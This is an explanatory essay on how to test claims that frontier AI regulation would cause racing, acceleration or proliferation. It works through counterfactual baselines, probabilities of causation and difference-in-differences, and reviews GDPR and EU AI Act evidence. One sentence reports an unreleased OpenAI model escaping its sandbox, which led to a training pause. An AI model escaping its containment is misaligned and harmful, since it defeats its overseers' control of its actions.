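# Would AI regulation cause the harms its critics predict? How claims about racing and proliferation are tested

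## What does it mean to say that an AI rule would cause a harm?

Governments have begun to regulate the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and critics often object that proposed rules would cause harm. They say that a rule would make rivals race faster, that progress would jump once a pause ended, or that AI would spread to less careful developers. Supporters claim benefits, for instance that a rule would give safety researchers more time. Each of these claims about cause and effect compares a world with the rule to a world without it, and we can observe only one of the two.

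On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an outline for a federal law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a general pacing of the frontier. The rules would bind only companies at or near the frontier, as Parekh (2026) notes in his summary in *AI*. The government could block a model's training or internal use as well as its commercial release.

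The speed limit targets recursive self-improvement, in which developers use AI models to build better ones. Under the clause, which Lifland (2026) quotes in full in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a company that had trained a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait before using it to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models. Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and would let a qualified agency lengthen it substantially. As worded, the clause would still let the company sell the new model and continue its research with older ones during the wait. Amodei calls pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

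### A difference between two outcomes

The causal effect of a rule is the outcome with the rule minus the outcome without it, over the same period:

effect = (outcome with the rule) − (outcome without the rule)

The second term is the counterfactual, or baseline, which is what would happen if the rule were absent and everything that does not depend on the rule were the same. If the waiting period leads a company to hire more security staff, those hires are part of the rule's effect, so the counterfactual leaves them out. But it includes cheaper computer chips if their price falls for reasons unrelated to the rule, because that would happen with or without the rule.

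Some forecasters have already tried this subtraction on Amodei's wait. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a group that models the course of AI development, assumed generously that the wait began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement to a model. In the group's forecasting model, the wait delayed the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of wide distributions. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's latest forecasting model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. A 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They say the delay is that small because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new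 one. Both calculations rest on the same group's forecasting model, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) supposed that six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from the point of no return. A 14-day wait for each makes 84 days in total. He acknowledged that this assumes no progress during the waits. That assumption accounts for much of the difference between his 84 days and the 37 that Gould and Bostock got from a model in which research continues.

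All of these figures are delays. A critic who thinks the wait would speed AI up therefore has to name something that outweighs the delay, such as a rival who works faster in response, and give some reason to think it is large enough. The same subtraction is hard on the supporters. In his first essay on pacing, in September 2026, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that four months is not a year or two. (The wait is one element of five, and the agency could lengthen it, so this does not settle what the whole outline would achieve.)

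### Why before and after is not enough

People usually judge a rule by comparing the years before it with the years after it. This comparison attributes to the rule the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime, which in AI is a great deal.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, METR found that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (between 1.3 and 3 times), and that around 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. Outsiders can't easily check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But the speed-up they describe happened while no waiting period was in force.

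Suppose that Congress passes the wait and it takes effect in January 2027. If the pace of progress was 1 before the rule and is 2 during 2027, critics can correctly report that AI sped up after the rule. But if the pace would have been 3 without the rule, the rule cut it by a third. The causal effect is 2 − 3 = −1, even though the before-and-after comparison gives 2 − 1 = +1.

Rules and pauses also do not arrive at random times. A confounder influences both whether a rule is adopted and the outcome that people later blame on it, and rapid progress is a likely one in this field. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Such a model is alarming because it is capable, and a company whose models are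 improving fast enough to prompt a pause may well go on improving them quickly afterward. If so, anyone who compared companies that had paused with companies that had not would find the first group moving faster, and could easily conclude that pausing had sped up their progress when rapid progress had led them to pause.

### What "acceleration" can mean

The word "acceleration" gets used for at least five different outcomes. Evidence for one of them is often no evidence for another.

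Absolute acceleration means that someone, anywhere in the world, reaches some level of AI capability sooner than they would have without the rule. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* similarly defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level. A claim of absolute acceleration therefore needs a capability level, a place, and the dates when that level would be reached there with and without the rule.

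Relative catch-up means that the gap between a leader and a follower shrinks, either because the follower speeds up or because the leader slows down. These two causes have very different consequences for safety. Politicians mention relative catch-up more readily than any other harm. In October 2026, for example, Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, said that a global pause would be hard to enforce and could leave the United States behind China, MeriTalk reported.

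Suppose that without any rule, a leading country would reach some level of capability in month 12 and a following country would reach it in month 19. The dates in this example are invented, but the seven-month gap is close to the six or seven months that ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates between American and Chinese developers. Now suppose a rule binds only the leading country.

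| What happens | Leader arrives | Follower arrives | Leader's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | month 12 | month 19 | 7 months |
| Leader slows, follower carries on as before | month 16 | month 19 | 3 months |
| Leader slows, follower has less to copy and slows too | month 16 | month 21 | 5 months |
| Leader slows, follower speeds up | month 16 | month 17 | 1 month |
| Leader slows a great deal, follower carries on as before | month 21 | month 19 | −2 months |

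When the leader slows by four months and the follower carries on, the margin falls from seven months to three although nobody has sped up, and the world gets the capability four months later. Even in the last row, where the follower takes the lead, the first arrival anywhere is in month 19 instead of month 12. Someone who cares mainly about which country is ahead will count that row as a disaster, while someone who cares mainly about how long the world has to prepare may count it as a gain of seven months, though they may still worry about who arrives first. The only case in which anyone speeds up is the one where the follower moves from month 19 to month 17, and even there the first arrival comes later than it would have without the rule.

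The follower may slow too, because it benefits from what ChinaTalk calls drafting, after the way a cyclist saves effort by riding behind another. A follower can copy proven methods, buy cheaper data and train on the leader's outputs, and it has less to draw on when the leader publishes less. Researchers have to measure how much the follower saves this way.

A burst of progress after a pause is a separate case. During a pause, unused potential such as better chips may build up, and developers can use it all at once when the pause ends. This stored potential is called an overhang. Suppose capability would have grown by 10 points a year, but a pause stops growth for one year and capability then grows by 15 points in the next. That faster growth may be dangerous in itself because institutions get less time to adapt to each step. Yet after two years capability has risen by 15 points instead of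 20. The burst would count as absolute acceleration only if the total rise exceeded 20 points.

Developers or states race when they reduce safety effort to move faster than a rival. A waiting period could conceivably provoke this. If the period starts when training ends, a company might rush its checks during training to start the clock sooner. A waiting period could also discourage racing by assuring each company that the others must wait too. Researchers could test for either effect by measuring testing time and the staff and computing power devoted to safety. Release dates would be a poor substitute because racing can occur without changing them.

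Proliferation means that AI capabilities reach more actors, or less careful ones, than they would have without the rule. It usually happens through displacement, in which the restricted activity moves to another place, firm or tool instead of stopping. Since Amodei's law would bind only companies near the frontier, a researcher who disliked the wait could move to a smaller firm or another country. The move counts as proliferation only if capabilities spread with it. If ten engineers leave a large laboratory and build something that three other firms already sell, they spread little capability.

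### Which world without the rule?

Each of these harms is a difference from a baseline, which is what would have happened without the rule. A badly chosen baseline can therefore make a rule look harmful when it isn't, or hide a real harm. A common mistake is to assume that companies would build AI carefully and without hurry if there were no rule.

The companies were already competing hard when Amodei published his outline. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models the day before. Amodei describes a race in which the American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". If developers cut the same corners before and after a rule, the rule did not cause the corner-cutting, so a critic has to show that the rule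 would increase racing.

Laws already in force belong in the baseline too. In an earlier essay, Amodei listed three state laws that Anthropic had supported: SB 53 in California, RAISE in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reviewed such laws up to June 2026 in *Toward a Federal Framework*. It found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while the more modest ones, which mirror what the industry already does, had become law. A law that requires companies to do what they already do will do little to slow them down, and little to make them safer except by keeping them from backsliding. So a federal law that repeated those duties would add little burden or safety, and a forecast of its harms that started from an unregulated industry would wrongly include the burden that state laws already impose.

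Companies have also delayed some of their own work voluntarily. Anthropic announced several such delays together with Amodei's outline. It moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns from a mass of data. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on more capable successors, though it may use it for safety and security work immediately.

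A legal wait of 60 days would therefore add 46 days to the 14 that Anthropic already waits. For a company that has promised no wait, all 60 days would be new. If all the leading developers would wait 14 days anyway, the law would add 89 days of delay on Gould and Bostock's figures (126 minus 37). The 46-day and 89-day figures assume that the voluntary wait would last without a law. Parekh notes that Amodei presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, and a company might drop an experiment once a rival pulled ahead.

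How much delay a pause causes depends on which outcome is measured. Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining by six weeks, and its other research continues in the meantime. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) instead opened by saying that the company was postponing the release of its next model. Lifland's modelling estimates that the six-week pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, which he thinks is slightly too low.

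Outsiders also cannot see the baseline in this case. The writer at Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic ever saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone will decide when its security and alignment work is good enough to begin. This is a fair point about evidence, but it does not show that the delay is fictitious, and he does not claim that it does. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk. However, the size of the delay is the difference between two dates that Anthropic itself supplied.

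According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei said that Anthropic's delay was not a response to an incident or a credible concern about one, and that the company undertook it to hold itself to a higher standard. If Anthropic would have delayed anyway to protect its models from theft, the delay is part of the baseline for measuring a federal law's effects. If it delayed partly to make such a law more likely, or to be ready for one, some of the delay is an early effect of the law. The public evidence does not show how much each motive contributed, but Amodei describes the voluntary actions as first steps towards following his own framework, which suggests that the second motive played at least some part.

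OpenAI's pauses raise the same difficulty. Besides the pause in August, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September 2026 to do safety and security work. In *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay published the same day as Amodei's, OpenAI says that this did real harm to its competitive position, as The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reported. By early December OpenAI had released a new frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, called the latest. That release doesn't show that the pause caused no delay, or that a burst of development followed it. The delay is the difference between the date when the model appeared and the date when it would have appeared without the pause, and OpenAI has not published the second date. The episode does show that large American developers sometimes stop without a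 law that forces them to, so a forecast that treats uninterrupted training as the baseline will overstate how much training a legal pause would prevent.

### Which version of the rule?

People who argue about Amodei's proposal often mean different laws by "regulation", and their predictions may all be correct for the laws they have in mind.

Guthrie's warning about China concerned a global pause, which Amodei also rejects. It has little bearing on a wait of 60 to 90 days during which research continues. The outline is also half of a package. As The National reported, Amodei wants Congress to pass three bills that tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and to combine domestic rules with blocks on Chinese access to data centres abroad. A prediction that China would catch up under the wait alone therefore concerns a different policy from the one he proposed. Likewise, if Congress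 passed the wait without the export bills, no one could defend the wait by citing the benefits of the whole package.

The version that gets enacted may be weaker still. Tech Trenches observes that Amodei names no bill text, sponsor or committee for the speed limit. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had been promoting a draft bill in Congress. It would have let a court stop a model only if the Department of Commerce requested it and the model posed an immediate threat of losses above $1 billion, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The November outline proposes the opposite for state rules. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that a federal bill should be mainly a floor and that states should be free to go further in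 most areas. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with much of the outline but predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong legislation in practice, according to Common Dreams (2026).

The effect of a rule as its author describes it is different from the effect of campaigning for it, which depends on what becomes law. Suppose that a strong version of a rule would lower the chance of some disaster by 5 points and has a 20% chance of becoming law, while a diluted version would raise it by 1 point and has an 80% chance. The strong version is clearly good, but campaigning for it changes the expected risk by only 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 1 = −0.2 points. With other numbers, the campaign could look excellent or harmful. Nora Belrose makes this distinction in her argument against a pause, where she compares an ideal pause with a realistic one. Both sides should make it, because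 comparing a regulator's ideal law with the messy market that exists is as unfair as comparing a messy law with an ideal market.

Some people who want much stricter rules also claim that a particular rule would cause harm. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that case-by-case approval of models would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams quotes them. This claim needs a counterfactual like any other. Approval would make matters worse only if, without it, companies would have been more careful or the public would have pressed harder for rules that would actually slow AI development.

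### Predicting a harm and assigning blame

Before a law passes, people want to know how much it would change the chance of a harm, whereas after a harm has occurred, they want to know whether the law was responsible. These questions have different answers even when every number is known.

Suppose the chance of a harmful race, in which developers drop safety measures to beat each other, is 30% with an AI rule and 24% without it. The rule raises the chance by 6 percentage points. For a legislator weighing the rule in advance who regards all such races as equally bad, that increase, rather than the full 30%, counts against the rule.

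Suppose the rule passed and a race followed. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl, in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000), call the probability that the race would not have happened without the rule the probability of necessity. They showed that the two percentages alone do not determine it. In 100 situations like this one, 30 would end in a race with the rule and 24 would end in a race without it, but these totals do not determine how many of the 30 would also have ended in a race without the rule.

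| | Race either way | Race only with the rule | Race only without the rule | No race either way | Share of the 30 races that needed the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule never prevents a race | 24 | 6 | 0 | 70 | 20% |
| Rule prevents some races | 15 | 15 | 9 | 61 | 50% |
| Rule prevents every race that would have occurred without it | 0 | 30 | 24 | 46 | 100% |

In the top row the rule only ever does harm, and it is responsible for 6 of the 30 races. In the bottom row it stops 24 races and starts 30 others. The net change is 6 in each row. The chance that a race under the rule needed the rule is therefore at least 6/30, or 20%, and may be as high as 100%. The general lower bound is

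(chance with the rule − chance without it) ÷ chance with the rule,

or zero if that is negative. The upper bound is the chance of no race without the rule divided by the chance of a race with it, or 100% if that is smaller. Here 76/30 is well above 1, so the upper bound does nothing.

If a race is likely anyway, a rule can be responsible for only a small share of the races that happen under it. If the chance of a race is 85% without the rule and 90% with it, then out of 100 situations, 90 would lead to a race under the rule and 85 would without it. At least 5 of the 90 races therefore needed the rule. At most 15 did, because a race would have been avoided without the rule in only 15 situations. The share is between 5/90 and 15/90, or roughly 6% to 17%. A critic who says that companies are already in an all-out race therefore limits how much of that race a future rule could be blamed for.

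These bounds assume what Tian and Pearl call exogeneity, which means that whether a place has the rule is unrelated to how it would have fared with or without it. Confounding violates this assumption. Suppose that 150 places have a rule, of which 100 are tense and 50 calm, and 150 places don't, of which 70 are tense and 80 calm. Suppose also that a race breaks out in 40% of tense places and 10% of calm ones, whether or not they have the rule. Among the places with the rule there are 40 + 5 = 45 races, or 30%. Among those without it there are 28 + 8 = 36, or 24%. These are the same percentages as in the example, but here the rule has no effect. Legislators adopted it more often in tense places, where races were more likely. The lower bound of 20% would be wrong here, since all 45 races in places with the rule may have happened without it.

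Narrowing the range to exactly 20% requires a further assumption, monotonicity, which says that the rule never prevents a race. This may be reasonable for some rules, but it is doubtful for a waiting period, because one of the arguments for common rules is that they do prevent races. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI argues in its essay that shared standards would keep more cautious companies from falling behind. If a waiting period prevents even some races, monotonicity fails and the share can exceed 20%. With the two percentages held fixed, the more races a rule prevents, the larger the share of the remaining races that it must have caused. A rule that does a great deal of good can therefore have a high probability of necessity, so this probability does not measure how bad the rule was.

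Because the range from 20% to 100% includes values on both sides of 50%, these figures cannot show whether a rule was "more likely than not" responsible for a harm. A larger sample would not help. Settling the question would require evidence about the mechanism, such as internal records that show why a company cut its testing. Who should have to provide that proof is a separate question.

### Estimating the missing outcome

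When a rule is already in force, researchers can try to estimate what would have happened without it by studying places or firms it does not cover.

Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group under a rule with the change in a similar group not under it. Suppose developers in one country gained 10 points on an index of AI capability in the year before a rule and 13 in the year after, while developers elsewhere gained 9 and then 14.

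| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the rule | 10 | 13 | +3 |
| Not under the rule | 9 | 14 | +5 |
| Difference | | | −2 |

Progress under the rule sped up by 3 points, so a before-and-after study would show an acceleration. But progress elsewhere sped up by 5 points. If the regulated developers would also have sped up by 5 points without the rule, then the rule slowed their progress by 2 points.

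The method's main assumption, which economists call parallel trends, is that without the rule the two groups would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. Researchers usually check whether the groups moved together for several years beforehand. If they did, the assumption is more credible but not proven, because something else may affect only one group in the year the rule begins. The method also assumes that nobody reacts early. If companies rush to finish models before the rule begins, development looks unusually fast the year before, and the rule looks more restrictive than it was. If companies follow a rule voluntarily before it is law, as Anthropic has with its 14 days, the rule looks less restrictive than it was.

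A third assumption, that the rule does not affect the comparison group, is hard to satisfy in AI. Suppose that some researchers leave the regulated country because of the rule and add 1 point to progress elsewhere. Without the rule, developers elsewhere would have sped up by 4 points instead of 5. The rule then slowed the regulated group by 1 point, but the method's estimate is 2. The same table would also result if developers elsewhere build partly on the regulated group's models and lose 1 point when those models come later. Without the rule they would have sped up by 6, so the rule slowed the regulated group by 3 points, but the estimate is still 2.

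This is a serious limitation for these claims. If critics are right that rivals speed up in response to a rule, then rivals can't serve as a comparison group for measuring its effects, at least until someone has measured their response separately. For Amodei's wait, the natural comparison groups would be Chinese developers and American firms below the threshold, but neither is unaffected. Chinese developers benefit from following American ones closely, and American firms below the threshold might hire people away from those above it.

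Synthetic control addresses another weakness, which is that no single group may resemble the regulated one. Researchers build a weighted mix of unaffected units that closely matches the affected unit before the rule, then use that mix to estimate what would have happened without the rule. Suppose a regulated country has index levels of 15, 21 and 27 in the three years before a rule and 31 in the year after it. Of two unregulated countries, A grows slowly and B grows quickly.

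| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 (rule in force) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated country | 15 | 21 | 27 | 31 |
| Country A | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Country B | 20 | 30 | 40 | 52 |
| Half A, half B | 15 | 21 | 27 | 34 |

From year 3 to year 4 the regulated country gained 4 points, while A gained 2 and B gained 12. A researcher could therefore make the rule look helpful by using only A as the comparison, or very harmful by using only B. The average of the two neighbours matches the regulated country exactly in all three earlier years. In year 4 that average is 34 and the regulated country is at 31, so the estimated effect of the rule is 31 − 34 = −3 points.

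The estimate assumes that the mix would have kept tracking the country without the rule, and that no separate shock hit the country, A or B in year 4. If B gained its extra points from a new data centre unrelated to the rule, part of the −3 reflects that data centre rather than the rule. The estimate also assumes, as before, that the rule did not affect A or B. Three earlier years is a short history, and with enough countries to mix, some blend will match it by chance. A common check is to pretend that each unregulated country had the rule and see how large a gap appears there. If gaps of 3 points are common, the −3 is weak evidence that the rule had an effect. This check is informative with dozens of countries or hundreds of firms, but less so for frontier AI developers, because there are only a handful of them.

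Both methods need a rule that has been in force for a while. Amodei's waiting period does not exist yet, but data protection law has applied to thousands of firms for years, and other firms are not subject to it.

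## Do rules on data and AI slow the firms they govern?

The argument that regulation makes a country fall behind foreign rivals depends on the rules slowing the firms they govern. Economists have mostly tested whether rules do this by studying ones older than any AI law, and much of the research is on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018. Firms that handle the personal data of people in the EU must, among other things, obtain consent and erase data on request, and they risk fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue.

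### Venture capital after the GDPR

*Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) examines venture capital deals, in which investors buy shares in young companies, from 2014 to 2019. After enforcement began, monthly deals for EU technology ventures fell by 26.1% relative to American ones in a difference-in-differences comparison. The result was similar when ventures in the rest of the world were the comparison group. European and American deals had moved together before 2016, which supports the comparison.

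The pattern within Europe also points to the GDPR as the cause. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), the drop was about 31% for ventures that rely heavily on data, and it was larger for companies that sell to consumers than for those that sell to businesses. A general European slump would not obviously have hit data businesses hardest. The timing fits too, since the peer-reviewed version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, reports much smaller effects between 2016, when the law passed, and 2018, when enforcement began. The fall was steepest in the first six months of enforcement, and only part of it persisted into 2019.

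Foreign investors retreated furthest, as Jia and colleagues found when they sorted the deals by where the investor was based.

| Investor's home | Fall in number of EU deals, relative to US | Fall in amount per deal |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the EU | 22.2% | 41.9% |
| Another EU country | 15.8% | 35.8% |
| Same country as the venture | 12.1% | 28.1% |

These percentages overstate Europe's loss if some of the money moved into the comparison group. If Europe and America each had 100 deals a month and investors shifted ten from Europe to America, Europe would have 90 and America 110. European deals would then be down 18% relative to American ones, although Europe had lost only 10%. Jia and colleagues note that a country which exports capital may keep more of it at home when another country tightens its rules. But diversion could explain both comparisons only if money had also moved to the rest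 of the world on a similar scale, which seems unlikely.

Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, used a stricter design called a triple difference. They compared data-heavy industries with other industries in Europe, before and after the GDPR, and then subtracted the same comparison for the United States. This removes the effect of anything that hit all European industries equally. They still found a 19.2% relative fall in financing rounds that involved American investors and no European ones. A chart in NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) shows why the extra subtraction was useful. After the GDPR, European investors did fewer deals in American ventures as well as European ones. That could be because the GDPR also applies to American firms with European customers, but a broader problem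 among European investors would produce the same pattern.

Together, these studies are good evidence that the GDPR discouraged investors. But they measure deals and money, and a deal is only an early step towards a product. They cannot show how many useful products Europe lost, or what people gained in privacy.

### The missing apps

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. They found that the number of available apps fell by about a third between the end of 2017 and the end of 2018, and that launches of new apps fell by 47.2% after the GDPR took effect. They attribute both falls to the law.

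The researchers acknowledge that they had no comparison group. Of the apps whose developers were in the EU, 42.1% left the store in the year after the GDPR. In six countries outside the EU, including India, Japan and Russia, the share was between 37.7% and 50%. The GDPR may have affected apps everywhere, since a developer in India must comply if the app handles the data of people in the EU. Something else may instead have caused apps to leave the store worldwide.

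Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) think Google, rather than the GDPR, caused the fall in the number of apps on its Play store. In December 2017 Google announced a minimum technical standard for apps, and it then removed outdated ones on a large scale for the first time in the store's ten years. The store lost 116,654 apps in a single day at the end of March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR applied, and about half a million more by the end of April. Apple's store, which had always cleared out old apps, was already shrinking before the GDPR and lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after it.

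Janßen and colleagues do offer evidence beyond timing. Apps that asked for sensitive information were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter (29.7% against 15.6%), and the apps that left had received fewer updates than those that stayed. But a purge of outdated apps would also remove those that nobody updated, and the Oxford researchers add that Google was removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy, which could explain the first pattern. A survey of 650 German developers provides stronger evidence. One in seven reported having removed an app over the new requirements and costs, which shows that the law drove some apps out, but not that it drove out a third of them.

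The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to Google, because launches on Apple's store also roughly halved by late 2018. Janßen and colleagues take this as a sign that the GDPR was responsible, but a worldwide slowdown in the app business would also have affected both stores. Launches began to fall before the law took effect, perhaps because developers were anticipating it or perhaps for other reasons. The evidence that the GDPR reduced launches is still better than the evidence that it caused the mass exit, but the 47.2% figure may be too high because it is a before-and-after comparison.

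How much was lost also depends on which apps disappeared. The apps that left around the time of the GDPR made up about a third of the store but only 3.3% of its use, on average. The apps that developers never launched may matter more. The number of new apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as launches overall, so many of the missing apps would probably have been popular. If developers had been able to tell in advance which apps would succeed, higher costs would mostly have stopped the unpopular ones.

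Janßen and colleagues estimate how much users lose from the fall in launches, using a model of the long run, when every app on the store dates from the years with fewer launches. If an app's success is completely unpredictable, users lose 32% of their consumer surplus, meaning what the apps are worth to them beyond what they pay. If success is slightly predictable, as the installation figures imply, the loss is 17.5%. Both results also assume that the GDPR caused the whole fall in launches. The economists compare a loss of about $29 per user per year with a privacy gain of $1 to $11, based on outside estimates of what people would pay for apps to request fewer sensitive permissions. They have little confidence in their conversion into dollars and decline to judge from these results alone whether the GDPR was worth having.

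### French firms with 49 employees

A rule can also slow firms it does not yet bind. French labour law adds duties once a firm has 50 employees, including a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, uses patents to test whether firms innovate less to avoid reaching that size.

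Their data cover 182,347 French firms between 1994 and 2007. Larger firms are generally more likely to hold patents, but the share of patenting firms dips just below 50 employees. Firms near that threshold might differ from others for unrelated reasons, so the economists also tested how 20,640 exporting manufacturers responded when demand grew in the foreign markets they already sold to. Firms usually patented more when this demand grew, but those with 45 to 49 employees responded much less than expected from the general pattern for firms of their size. This is stronger evidence than the dip because growth in foreign demand, such as Chinese demand for car parts, does not depend on how many workers a French supplier employs.

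Aghion and colleagues used a model to estimate the effect on the whole economy. In the model, the duties act like a tax of about 2.6% on profits and lower total innovation by 5.7%, enough to cut annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. An earlier version estimated a 5.4% loss, with four-fifths of it due to firms innovating less and the rest to there being fewer or smaller firms. Nobody observed the French economy without the duties, so these totals are less secure than the finding about firms near the line.

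The harm is confined to minor improvements. The number of patents that later inventors cited heavily, or whose text was unusually novel, did not fall. A simple count of patents would not show this difference. A firm that expects to bear the cost of growing past 50 employees has reason to attempt an innovation big enough to take it well beyond that threshold. The study does not measure what employees gained from the duties, and Aghion and colleagues say the rules could still be worth having if society values job security highly enough.

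### What can the EU AI Act tell us so far?

The first cost forecasts for the AI Act appeared within months of the European Commission's proposal in April 2021. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the proposal, predicted that it would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. Commentators also quoted a 17% figure from a study ordered by the Commission, as if it applied to all AI. Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank that helped write the study, objected to both claims. They said that 17% was the extra cost of a high-risk system for a firm that did not already meet any of the requirements. High-risk systems are those in sensitive uses such as hiring, and the Commission expected them to make up 5% to 15% of applications.

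The dispute was largely about which baseline to use. If a tenth of AI spending goes to high-risk systems, a 17% surcharge on that tenth adds 1.7% to the total. If firms would have done half of the required testing and record-keeping anyway, the Act adds about 0.85%. Even the correct figure measures only cost, and showing how much that cost would slow firms down requires a further argument.

Nobody can check these forecasts against the outcome, because the Act's most expensive duties do not apply yet. Its duties for general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers build, have applied since August 2025. But the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review. Most research so far therefore measures how people reacted to the prospect of the Act.

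*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation*, published by the International Monetary Fund, compared firms' share returns around the EU's April 2021 proposal to regulate AI. Firms with a deeper presence in the EU and faster AI hiring earned higher returns. The study's explanation is that experience with EU regulation helps a firm cope with the new rules. But this gain is relative to other firms, and a rule that burdened newcomers more than established firms could raise the established firms' share prices while reducing innovation overall.

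Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* describes a survey in which a third of European developers at small technology companies said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, while 60% said they had not. Data handling and safety checks were the main reasons, so the answers probably reflect both the AI Act and the GDPR. They also don't distinguish harmless features that companies dropped to avoid paperwork from features that failed a safety check, which the rules are meant to stop.

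The broadest study of the question, *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026), used 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office. It found that innovation in the EU did not fall in absolute terms after the GDPR, the AI Act or the European Green Deal, a package of climate policies. The EU also outperformed the United States in AI and green technology patents.

AI patenting was already growing, so the absence of an absolute fall is weak evidence by itself. The comparison with the United States is more useful, and Tomić and Dragičević also built synthetic controls from a panel of 33 countries. But the EU introduced the AI Act alongside large subsidies, including €43 billion under its Chips Act, and patents may have risen because of that money. The GDPR is the cleanest test because it came without such a package. In that case, the number of privacy patents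 fell relative to other countries, while the number of high-quality ones rose, which resembles the French result. The study's most favourable comparisons are therefore those where the effect of regulation is hardest to separate from that of subsidies.

### Is regulation why Europe has few leading AI firms?

Europe regulates technology more heavily than the United States and has fewer leading AI companies. The two places also differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone doesn't show that regulation explains the gap.

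Capital is the most obvious of these. AI companies now receive nearly half of all venture capital worldwide, according to the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025), which recommends strengthening Europe's capital base. A region with less money for risky companies would struggle to produce AI leaders under any rules. Electricity also costs industry more in Europe than in the United States, which raises the cost of running a data centre. The evidence on talent is less clear. Reports on European competitiveness warn that regulation drives researchers away, but Tomić and Dragičević found a net flow of AI inventors from the United States to the EU. Their finding doesn't rule out a shortage of talent at the frontier, because many people who build AI systems aren't named on patents.

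Tomić and Dragičević used 627 country-year observations to estimate what causes the gap in research and development spending between the EU and the United States. They attribute roughly 2% of it to the strictness of regulation and the rest to structural causes such as capital markets, the mix of industries and public research funding. The 2% figure deserves some caution because national measures of regulation go together with many other things that are hard to control for, which is why Aghion and colleagues compared firms within France. Some of the structural causes are also partly products of law, such as the fragmentation of Europe's capital markets, so a critic of European law in general could attribute more of the gap to it than a critic of the EU's AI rules could attribute to those rules.

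Causation may also run the other way. Aghion and colleagues mention the possibility that innovative countries are less likely to adopt strict labour laws, and the same could be true of AI rules. A government with no leading AI company to protect gives up less by regulating strictly, so the lack of leading firms could help to explain the regulation.

In the 1980s, long before the EU had rules on AI, many people already worried that heavy regulation was making Europe lag behind the United States and Japan. The AI Act cannot have caused a gap that existed before it. It could still widen that gap or make it harder to close, and critics would need to support that claim.

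### When rules spur innovation

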